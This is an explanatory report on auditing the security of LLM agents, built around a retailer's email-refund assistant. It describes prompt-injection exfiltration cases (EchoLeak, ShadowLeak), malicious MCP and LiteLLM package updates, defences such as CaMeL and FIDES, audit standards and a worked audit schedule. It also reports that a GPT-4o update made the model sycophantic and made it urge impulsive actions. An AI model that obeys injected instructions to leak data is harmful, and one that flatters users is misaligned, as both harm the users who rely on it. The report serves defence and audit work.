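CaMeL, a design published in 2025, tries to keep an agent useful by preventing untrusted text from determining its actions. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, explains that it uses a privileged model to work from the user's request and a quarantined model to handle content that may be malicious. Ordinary software tracks the source of each piece of data and checks whether the plan is allowed to send it to its destination.

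If a user asked for a summary of recent e-mails, the plan would be to fetch them, summarise them and display the result. Instructions in an e-mail to open a confidential file couldn't add that step to the plan. They could still distort the summary, or make it include an image address containing another message from the same batch, so the software's rules would also have to treat displaying the summary as a way for data to leave the system.

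Agent Communications Vault's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. An undefended agent completed 84%, so CaMeL completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

The retailer can't copy CaMeL directly, because its customers' requests are untrusted. The retailer's developers could instead write the plan in advance. A quarantined model would read each e-mail and return only an order number and one of five reasons for the complaint. Program code would then check that the order belonged to the sender and apply the returns policy. A customer could still lie about a broken kettle, but couldn't add a tool call to the plan. The assistant would handle unusual requests badly, so staff would have to take those over.

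In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, now included FIDES, which gives developers this kind of separation ready-made. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft also wrote that most agents in service still relied on a warning in the system prompt or a hand-made list of permitted actions. The company was promoting a product, but it was also admitting that few agents used such designs.

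The evidence that they resist a determined attacker is also thin. According to Vaughan (2026), a June survey found that the developers of CaMeL, FIDES and three similar systems had tested them only against static attacks. An auditor examining one of these systems should check that every route by which data can leave passes through the system, and that the labels are right, since a single tool that marks web pages as trusted would undo the protection.

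### Logs for detecting and reconstructing a leak

In its e-mail, Aim also told Copilot not to mention the message as a source, so the user would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image. Investigators therefore can't rely on the sources a model cites. The retrieval software has to record what it supplied, and all log entries for a request need the same request number so that investigators can join the records.

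| Record | What it should contain | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The identity, sender and cryptographic hash of every item in the model's input | Which outside text was present |
| Model | The full input, the unfiltered output, and the model and prompt versions | What the text made the model do |
| Filters | Each decision, and the output after any changes | Which control missed the attack |
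| Tools | Each call and its result, and the person on whose behalf the agent acted | What the agent opened or changed |
| Outgoing traffic | The time, the full address and the machine that sent the request | Where the data went |

The identity in the tool record matters because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. EchoLeak used only access the employee already had.

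These records can also trigger alerts. A useful rule would flag any answer that contains an external address and was generated from input containing both an outside e-mail and a confidential file. Operators also have to protect the logs, which gather the same confidential text in one place. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping records of prompts, sources and outgoing traffic, with regard for privacy.

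The customer may not be able to collect all of this. In EchoLeak, a company's network monitor could have recorded the browser's normal-looking request to Teams, but not the request to the attacker, which came from Microsoft's server. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, would have left even less on the customer's network. The security company Radware, which found the attack, describes in *ShadowLeak* how an e-mail with hidden instructions made the agent send Gmail data straight from OpenAI's servers. The user had to have connected Gmail and asked for sources from the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

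Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* reports that OpenAI confirmed the fix on 3 September. During those weeks, a customer who suspected a leak would have needed OpenAI's records to trace it.

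An auditor can test for this gap harmlessly by having the agent fetch a page with a unique address from a server the auditor controls. The auditor then asks the customer's security staff to find the request in their logs. If they can't, the customer needs a contract that requires the provider to keep such records and hand them over within a set time. The retailer can log its order lookups and refunds itself because its own code makes them. If it switched on a web-search tool that runs on its model provider's servers, it would need the provider's logs too.

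## Two agent components that became malicious after they were trusted

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, but harmful changes can also arrive without customers noticing. In September 2025, a tool that let AI agents send e-mail began copying its users' messages to a stranger. In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting applications to language models. These versions stole passwords and access keys. Earlier versions of both components were clean, so an auditor could have correctly found nothing wrong with either one and still left the operator exposed to the next update.

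### What an MCP server and a model gateway do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for connecting language models to outside services and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format. It describes each tool to the application, carries out tool calls and returns the results. The retailer could install an MCP server for its mail service instead of writing its own code. The model would output a call with an address, a subject and a message, and the server would send the e-mail from the retailer's account.

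A model gateway connects an application to several model providers. The application sends every request in one format, and the gateway translates it for whichever provider will answer. FutureSearch, the research company that published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), uses LiteLLM as a gateway to balance quality, speed and cost. A gateway needs an access key for each provider, and it handles every prompt and reply.

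### postmark-mcp and the added line

Postmark, a service that sends e-mail for companies, had its own MCP server but says it never published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that found the malicious code, someone else copied Postmark's code from GitHub and released it on npm as postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied outgoing e-mails to an address the publisher controlled.

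Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18. After sending an e-mail, the tool returns the message number, the main recipient and the subject to the model, but not the blind-copied address, so nothing in the model's input would have revealed the theft.

Koi reports that the package copied every e-mail, but in Snyk's listing the extra line is in the tool for ordinary messages and not in the tool for messages based on templates. Companies often use templates for password resets and invoices, so some of the most sensitive e-mails may not have been copied. A tester who tried only the template tool would have missed the copying.

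Koi also warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before turning malicious. In Snyk's timeline, the first version of postmark-mcp appeared on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so users had about two days to develop any trust. The number of clean versions is weak evidence of a package's record if its publisher can release fifteen of them in two days.

Nobody knows how many people the package affected. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails leaked every day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, and it calls its numbers a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, but one company can download a package many times.

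The publisher deleted the package from npm after hearing from Koi, but copies already installed kept running. Similar impostors have appeared since. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) describes one that imitated an official MCP server for databases and sent details of the user's machine to an outside address when installed.

### How attackers altered LiteLLM

LiteLLM was a genuine project, and the attackers reached it through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and technology chief, describe what they believe happened:

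1. LiteLLM's automated release pipeline ran Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use.
2. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the pipeline ran the altered scanner.
3. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish their own versions.

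They uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the Python package registry, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release in LiteLLM's public source code.

The harmful code in 1.82.7 ran only when someone used LiteLLM's gateway server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of computers managed together), it also tried to install itself on the cluster's other machines.

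FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware had a bug that made it keep launching new copies of itself until one of the company's machines crashed. An MCP plugin in a code editor had brought LiteLLM onto that machine without the engineer choosing to install it. LiteLLM was a dependency of the plugin, meaning a package the plugin needed to work.

### Checking the press account

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the altered package was available for three hours and downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The project's incident report, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), puts the time at about 40 minutes and gives no download count. Two other sources explain most of the difference. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted the downloads in PyPI's public data, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the registry's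 own figures.

| Account | Time available | Downloads of the altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 3 hours | Nearly 47,000 |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The press account evidently paired FutureSearch's count, which covers only 46 minutes, with a window of about three hours. The longer window matches a timeline from the security company Integrity360, which puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC.

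PyPI's figures are the most credible because it hosted the files and blocked them. It received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload, so if LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes were right, PyPI would have blocked the package before anyone had reported it. The best estimate is therefore that the package was available for about two and a half hours and was downloaded at least 119,000 times. The press account is roughly right about the time but far too low on downloads. Many of the downloads were probably automated and repeated, so there must be fewer victims than downloads.

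Help Net Security also states that the package contained an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw. LiteLLM, PyPI and FutureSearch all describe a program that steals credentials and do not mention the bot. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to a campaign it calls TeamPCP.

### Why a correct audit gave no protection

Both attacks count as inference-time vulnerabilities because they worked through a tool and through serving software, without changing a model's weights. Replacing the model with a clean copy would have removed a backdoor from poisoned training data, but it would not have stopped either attack. Neither attack needed prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would still have sent its e-mails through the altered tool.

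Suppose the retailer's auditor had read all the code of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 on 16 September and passed it. The finding would still be true of that version. But if the retailer's software fetched the newest version whenever it restarted, it could have stopped using the audited version a day later. The same applies to LiteLLM 1.82.6, which the company later confirmed was clean by comparing the release with its source code.

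An auditor who looked beyond the code could have exposed the impostor on the first day by asking Postmark whether it published the npm package. This question wouldn't have helped with LiteLLM, which was a real project. But for both components, an auditor could have reported that the retailer's installation accepted any new release without review, whatever the code contained at the time.

### Changes that make an audit out of date

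A re-audit trigger is a change or event that makes an earlier audit's findings insufficient. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates as a separate stage because they spread automatically, often without manual review, through channels that users already trust. It also notes that the company running an application typically can't see the decisions its suppliers made.

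The table applies this to the retailer's assistant. The third column lists what the retailer is likely to hear about each change, since this depends on its contracts and settings.

| What changes | Who controls the change | Whether the retailer is told | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider; the retailer too, if it can choose a fixed version | Usually for a new model name, less reliably for a change under the same name | Jailbreaks, injected instructions, and harmless e-mails to count false alarms |
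| System prompt | The retailer; the provider may add hidden instructions | Yes for its own text, perhaps not for the provider's | Refund-policy tests, injected instructions, a search for passwords in the input |
| Tools | The retailer, or whoever publishes the MCP server | Not if updates install automatically | Each tool's real effects compared with the call, including recipients and amounts |
| Permissions | The retailer's administrators, or a supplier that changes its default settings | Its own staff know, but perhaps not those responsible for the assistant | Direct requests with the wrong credentials, and refunds above $100 |
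| Retrieval store | Anyone who can edit help pages | Seldom for each edit | A marked page, plus a review of who can edit |
| Dependencies | Outside developers, and the developers they depend on | Often not | File hashes, outgoing connections, and a full run on the isolated copy |
| Filters | The retailer, or the company that runs the filter | Not always, if the filter runs on a supplier's servers | Known attacks, a new adaptive search, and harmless e-mails |

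The retailer can keep a dated record of its own changes and have each one trigger the relevant tests. Suppliers' changes are harder to detect because the retailer may see no sign of them. The retailer can use its contracts to ask suppliers for notice, and it can send the same small set of test e-mails every day to check for changes in behaviour.

### An update that changed ChatGPT's behaviour

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 altered the safety behaviour of a model already in service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI linked to risks for mental health and to emotional over-reliance. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's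 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The model kept the same name throughout, so an audit report that identified it only as "GPT-4o" could refer to any of its versions.

Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed the system prompt had changed too, based on prompts he said he had extracted before and after the withdrawal. OpenAI had released a model that failed one of its own written criteria. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, pointed out that the company's published rules for its models had a whole section against sycophancy.

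The case shows that a supplier can change a model's safety behaviour without changing the product's name. It concerns how the model responds to its users, so it isn't evidence that the update weakened resistance to attack. A similar change could cost the retailer money, since a more agreeable model might approve more undeserved refunds.

### Projects that release every day

The 2026 report on AI agent security from OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* tracks 53 agent projects. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* says the figures come from an April snapshot of GitHub data. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 projects, or 13%, released updates at least daily. The fastest averaged one every eight hours.

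At that rate, a project would publish about 1,095 versions between two yearly audits. If an audit took three weeks, 63 new versions would appear before the auditor delivered the report. These are upper limits on the number of versions an operator must review, because operators needn't install every release and many releases don't affect security. The 53 projects also aren't a random sample of agent software.

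Protection against this kind of attack has to work when software is installed, because more frequent audits alone wouldn't be enough. The altered LiteLLM was available on PyPI for two and a half hours, so a check at one random moment each week would have had a 1.5% chance of falling within that time. A weekly check of the retailer's own machines would have been more likely to find the package, but by then the malware would have sent out the passwords.

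### Version pinning and waiting periods

Version pinning means telling the installation software to use one exact version of a component. An operator that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have kept getting that version. LiteLLM reports that pinning protected its official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs to run.

Many others hadn't pinned it. PyPI compared the downloads of the altered versions with LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installations a minute:

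119,000 / 152 minutes ≈ 783 a minute

783 / 1,700 ≈ 46%

It concluded from a calculation like this that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the altered versions.

A version number alone is weak protection because it doesn't verify what a file contains. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. The installer rejects a file whose hash doesn't match. But a lock file protects only the builds that use it. If the retailer installs someone else's library, the library's own lock file doesn't control which version of LiteLLM is installed with it.

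Pinning also preserves faults. An operator that stays on an old version misses security fixes, and one that pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.16 would have kept the code that carried out the theft. Some components can't be pinned, such as an MCP server that runs on a supplier's machines or the model behind ChatGPT.

A dependency cooldown reduces the risk of updating by refusing any package published within, say, the last three days. This would have blocked both altered versions of LiteLLM. For postmark-mcp 1.0.16, the cooldown would have ended before Koi's report, which came eight days after that version's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September.

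Cooldowns also work only if someone finds the fault during the wait. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware only because it had installed the new version and the malware crashed. If every user waited three days, discovery would depend more on researchers who scan new packages. PyPI also warns that waiting delays urgent fixes, so operators need a way to let security updates through.

### Component inventories

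A component inventory lists every part of an application, with its version, source and hash. Some people call an AI system's inventory an AI bill of materials. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, an operator with a good inventory could have searched it for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and known within minutes which passwords to replace.

The inventory has to cover more than the finished application. FutureSearch got LiteLLM through a code editor plugin, and LiteLLM's own compromise began with a scanner in its release pipeline. The retailer would need to include its developers' machines and the tools its auditor uses. Koi adds that employees often install MCP servers without telling the security team, in which case no inventory lists them.

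Version labels can also be wrong. In Snyk's listing of postmark-mcp 1.0.18, the package description gives the version as 1.0.14, and the running server reports 1.0.0. An inventory built from either label would have recorded a version that predated the theft. Recording a hash of the installed files avoids this problem.

Batzolis and colleagues warn that suppliers or attackers can forge these records, and that a very detailed inventory can help an attacker who obtains it. Even an accurate inventory shows only what is installed. On 18 September, it would have correctly listed postmark-mcp 1.0.16, a week before Koi reported a problem with it.

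### Automated regression tests

Regression tests repeat earlier tests after a change to see whether a fixed fault has returned. The retailer could run them automatically on its isolated copy whenever the model, a prompt, a tool or a dependency changes, and block the update if any test fails.

The test would have had to send an e-mail through each tool to catch the fault in postmark-mcp, then compare the recipients in the mail service's record with those in the tool call. Checking only the tool's own reply would have missed the extra recipient. For LiteLLM, the test could have detected an attempted connection to an unfamiliar domain, and the malware would have stolen nothing of value from the isolated copy. LiteLLM's own pipeline lacked this isolation, and Dholakia and Jaff have since planned to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments.

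Regression tests are less decisive for the model, because its output varies. Suppose 3 of 300 injected e-mails produced a forbidden refund call before an update and 9 of 300 did afterwards. The rate tripled, but if the update had made no difference, an increase at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The retailer could rerun the test with more e-mails before deciding, but a project with three releases a day doesn't leave enough time for that.

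The tests also detect only faults that somebody thought to test for. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp could have passed every test in a suite of injection attacks if none examined the blind-copy field. Malicious code can also stay inactive until a certain date or when it detects a test environment, so the retailer still has to monitor outgoing traffic and recipients in the live application.

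## When standards and laws call for an audit, with a worked schedule

The retailer can run regression tests after every update, but those tests don't determine when it should bring an auditor back. The EU AI Act and a new Illinois law both require some companies to assess their AI or hire an auditor, but neither requirement covers an assistant that answers e-mails and issues small refunds. A European security standard covers the assistant and requires tests before release, but sets no dates for later tests. The retailer therefore has to write most of the schedule itself.

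### ETSI EN 304 223 and its 13 principles

The standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company can conform without following any of the recommendations.

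The standard isn't a law. Its entry in the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), links it to no EU directive or regulation. A business customer or an insurer could still require it by contract.

Duties depend on a company's role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators put one into service and maintain it. The retailer does both, because it wrote the system prompt, connected the tools and runs the assistant. The 13 principles fall into five phases of a system's life:

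| Phase | Principles | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the assistant only the permissions that its job requires |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Keep an inventory of components and test before release |
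| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell customers how it uses and stores their e-mails |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Log what the assistant and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete the retrieval store and the saved settings |

ETSI is strictest about testing before release. Developers must security-test whatever they release, and operators must test a system before they deploy it. Anyone who plans to use a released model must re-run evaluations on it, so the retailer can't rely on its provider's published scores alone. ETSI recommends hiring independent testers but doesn't require it.

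The standard also says developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but it doesn't define "major". The retailer's staff might consider a one-sentence edit to the system prompt minor even if it removed a refund rule. The provider decides whether a change to the model itself is major, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the model's behaviour without changing its name.

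A stricter duty requires developers and operators to do new threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting, at any stage of the system's life. If the retailer raised its refund limit from $100 to $200, it would have to revise its threat model, but it could conform without repeating any attacks.

At end of life, the standard requires secure deletion of the relevant data and configuration, but it doesn't require a test that the deletion worked. Batzolis and colleagues list what can go wrong after retirement: access keys may still work, old model weights may contain data that someone can extract, and an attacker may claim a retired model's name.

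An auditor who takes criteria from this standard has to add detail. It sets no audit interval or pass mark, though it recommends that developers document how often to review a system. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but its numbered provisions do not. The provision on threat modelling names data poisoning and two attacks that reveal training data. A general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks would cover a hostile e-mail, but the retailer's criteria should name injection and take the tests from OWASP's guides.

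### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules on attack resistance apply to high-risk AI systems and mainly bind their providers. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act also applies to providers based outside the EU that supply systems there.

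A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it's part of a regulated product and affects safety. The retailer's assistant fits neither description. If it did, three articles would determine when the retailer had to examine it:

| Article | What the provider must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack | Before release and throughout its life |
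| 43 | Complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements | Before release and after any substantial modification |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | From release, throughout its life |

Article 15 covers both training-time and inference-time weaknesses. Its examples are poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It requires a system to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its outputs, though it doesn't mention prompt injection. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

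A conformity assessment under Article 43 is the Act's nearest equivalent to an audit, but for most high-risk uses providers carry it out themselves. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Providers therefore have a reason to list expected changes, such as new help pages, in the original assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all.

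Suppose the retailer wants its assistant to decide whether customers can pay in instalments. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and the retailer would be the provider because it built the assistant. It would need a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access required for compliance. This requirement exempts suppliers of free open-source tools, so it would probably not have covered LiteLLM.

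### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the adopted text:

| High-risk because of | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Its use, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Its role in a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

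The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its recitals that technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk date, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines that the Commission has yet to issue. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers interim advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline*, which isn't legally binding and predates the Omnibus.

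If a company releases a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company might put off a redesign that would make an older system more secure, because the redesign would also bring the system under the Act.

The Omnibus also lets some providers meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Complying with that act doesn't satisfy Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. Lawmakers have already moved the high-risk dates once, so an auditor should check the current text before relying on those dates.

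### Illinois's annual audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A frontier developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as the Act's biggest departure from similar laws in California and New York.

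A big retailer could easily exceed the revenue threshold, but not the computing threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10,000 e-mails of 500 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one 33-millionth of the threshold. But the Act's definition of a frontier model counts the operations used in the original training as well as in fine-tuning. A retailer with such revenue should therefore get legal advice before fine-tuning a frontier model.

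Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls. The Act addresses catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A single incident would have to involve more than ten million forbidden refunds of $100 each to pass that dollar threshold. A model provider could therefore pass its audit while its model still obeyed injected instructions in customers' e-mails.

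The Act is more useful to the retailer as a source of contract terms. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably needed, then signs a report describing the methods, any significant failures to comply and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, so the public would learn much more than it did from the Comet audit.

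These terms don't make the auditor fully independent, since the developer still chooses and pays it. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, which would make it harder for a second examiner to check the findings.

### Evidence at deployment, decisions in development

Even when a rule applies, the evidence it produces may come long after the choices that determine how secure a system is. Batzolis and colleagues examined 33 provisions from the AI Act, a NIST risk framework, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They assigned each provision to a stage in an LLM's life and classified it as shaping a decision, such as which training data to use, or producing evidence, such as a log or report. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and model development shaped decisions, while all 22 provisions on later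 stages produced evidence.

They conclude that governance evidence is concentrated around deployment, while the most consequential decisions are made earlier, when regulators have the least visibility. An organisation could meet every later requirement without anyone outside it having checked those decisions.

The result depends on the researchers' classification, which they call "interpretive", and some of it is debatable. They place Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, at the application stage and so among the provisions that produce evidence. But Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, so it also affects decisions. Reclassifying a few provisions like this one would weaken the pattern, though probably not reverse it.

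The finding also applies only partly to the retailer. Batzolis and colleagues use "development" to mean collecting data and training a model. The retailer's most important security decisions come later in their scheme, when it chooses the assistant's tools and permissions. The retailer can't review its provider's training choices in time to change them, but it can have someone examine its own design before developers connect the refund service.

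### Fixed-date, change-triggered and continuous audits

An organisation can audit on a fixed schedule, audit when the system changes, or collect evidence continuously. Each method leaves different gaps.

| | Fixed-date | Change-triggered | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Predictable, and mostly auditors' time | Rises with the number of changes | High to set up, then cheap to run apart from investigating alerts |
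| Independence | Easy to give to an outside firm | Usually low, because the operator's staff decide which changes count | Depends on who writes the checks and controls the results |
| What it misses | Faults that appear and do harm between audits | Changes that nobody reports, and new attacks on an unchanged system | Faults that nobody has written a check for |

A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the altered LiteLLM package, and so would a change-triggered audit if the retailer's software had installed the update without a notification. A continuous check on outgoing connections could have caught it.

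ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a method for continuous auditing. The operator turns each requirement into something that software can measure. The software then gathers evidence during development and operation, and the system's conformity status changes with the results. The operator can assess itself, use a third party or seek certification. One example in the document is a support-ticket assistant that might leak personal information, which is similar to the retailer's case.

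When it announced the specification, ETSI (2026) called traditional point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. A simple calculation supports this. If a fault appears at a random time, audits take place every T days, and each has an independent chance d of detecting it, the average delay before detection is

T × (1/d − 1/2)

On average, a yearly audit with a 90% chance of detecting the fault takes 223 days to find it, while a daily test with a 5% chance takes about 20 days.

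But repeated runs of the same test aren't independent. A daily test that doesn't check the blind-copy field would miss a tool like postmark-mcp every time, whereas an outside auditor might check it. The yearly audit is therefore most valuable for finding faults that the automated tests don't cover, and the auditor should spend little time repeating those tests.

Frequent testing needn't cost much. An ordinary refund uses about 15,000 input tokens, so 30 test e-mails a day would use 450,000. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that is about $490 a year. An outside audit lasting 15 working days at an assumed $2,000 a day would cost $30,000. But staff time could easily cost more than the tokens, because someone has to investigate failures and keep the tests up to date.

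### A schedule for the retailer's assistant

Suppose the retailer starts designing the assistant in January 2027 and plans to release it on 1 June. The table combines all three ways of timing audits. A stopping rule states in advance which result will halt the work or switch something off, so staff don't have to argue about it under pressure.

The last column shows what ETSI requires of a company that claims to follow its standard. The AI Act and the Illinois Act don't require any of these steps for this assistant. The owners, dates, evidence and stopping rules are illustrations.

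| Step | Owner | Evidence | Stopping rule | Required by the ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review, January 2027 | Product manager | Threat model, map of trust boundaries, list of permissions | Nobody connects a tool until a control outside the model limits the damage it could do | Threat analysis; only the permissions needed |
| Build tests, February to April | Lead developer | Results for each version, with file hashes | A version goes no further if a direct request obtains more than $100 or another customer's record | Security testing; a separate development environment |
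| Release gate, May | Head of security | Full test results, outside testers' report, comparison of test and live settings | No release if the test copy pays a forbidden refund | Testing before deployment; fresh evaluations of the chosen model |
| Regression tests, daily and before each update | Operations manager | Automated results and logs | Staff take over refunds if the copy pays a forbidden one, or if three of the day's 30 attack e-mails produce a forbidden refund call | Logging, but no regular tests |
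| Outside audit, every May from 2028 | Audit committee | Signed report, open findings, retest results | The refund tool goes off if a serious finding stays open for 30 days | None |
| Re-audit triggers, whenever something relevant changes | Head of security | Dated change record, revised threat model, repeated tests | The change waits until the tests pass | Threat modelling for changed settings |
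| Incident review, within five working days | A reviewer who didn't build the assistant | Preserved logs, replay of the attack, a new regression test | The affected tool stays off until the attack and reworded versions of it fail | Tested incident and recovery plans |
| Retirement, when the service ends | Operations manager and data owner | Deletion record, failed logins with every old credential | The project stays open while any old credential works | Secure deletion of data and configuration |

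The head of security, who decides on release, should not report to the product manager, who wants to launch on time. The audit committee hires the outside auditor for the same reason. If a senior manager overrides a stopping rule, the audit record should include the manager's name and reasons.

The schedule includes outside testing before release, although the standard only recommends it, because design faults are cheaper to fix before customers depend on the product. The retailer should book the testers for early May to leave time for repairs and a retest.

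The daily rule has to allow for chance. Suppose 1% of attack e-mails normally produce a forbidden refund call, which the refund service blocks. If a single call among 30 e-mails set off an alarm, staff would get a false alarm on 26% of days. A threshold of three calls would cut that to about one day in 300. If the underlying rate rose to 10%, the alarm would go off on 59% of days, so staff would probably notice within two days. A rise to 3% would take about 17 days to detect on average, so the operations manager should also review the combined results each month.

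The retailer has to decide for itself which changes call for a full retest. New help pages might need only the daily tests plus a check of who edited them. A new model, tool, permission or filter would require the assistant to pass the release gate again. A new purpose or source of data would also require a design review and a visit from the outside auditor. The instalment proposal would stop at the design review until the retailer had dealt with the AI Act.

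Some changes take effect before the retailer can test them. If the model provider replaces a model without offering the old version, the retailer can have staff approve every refund until the release-gate tests are complete. It should try this arrangement before launch to check that staff have enough time to read each case properly.

If an attack exposes EU customers' personal data, the law generally requires the retailer to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The retailer can't wait for the five-day review to finish, so someone has to preserve the logs and make an initial assessment on the first day.

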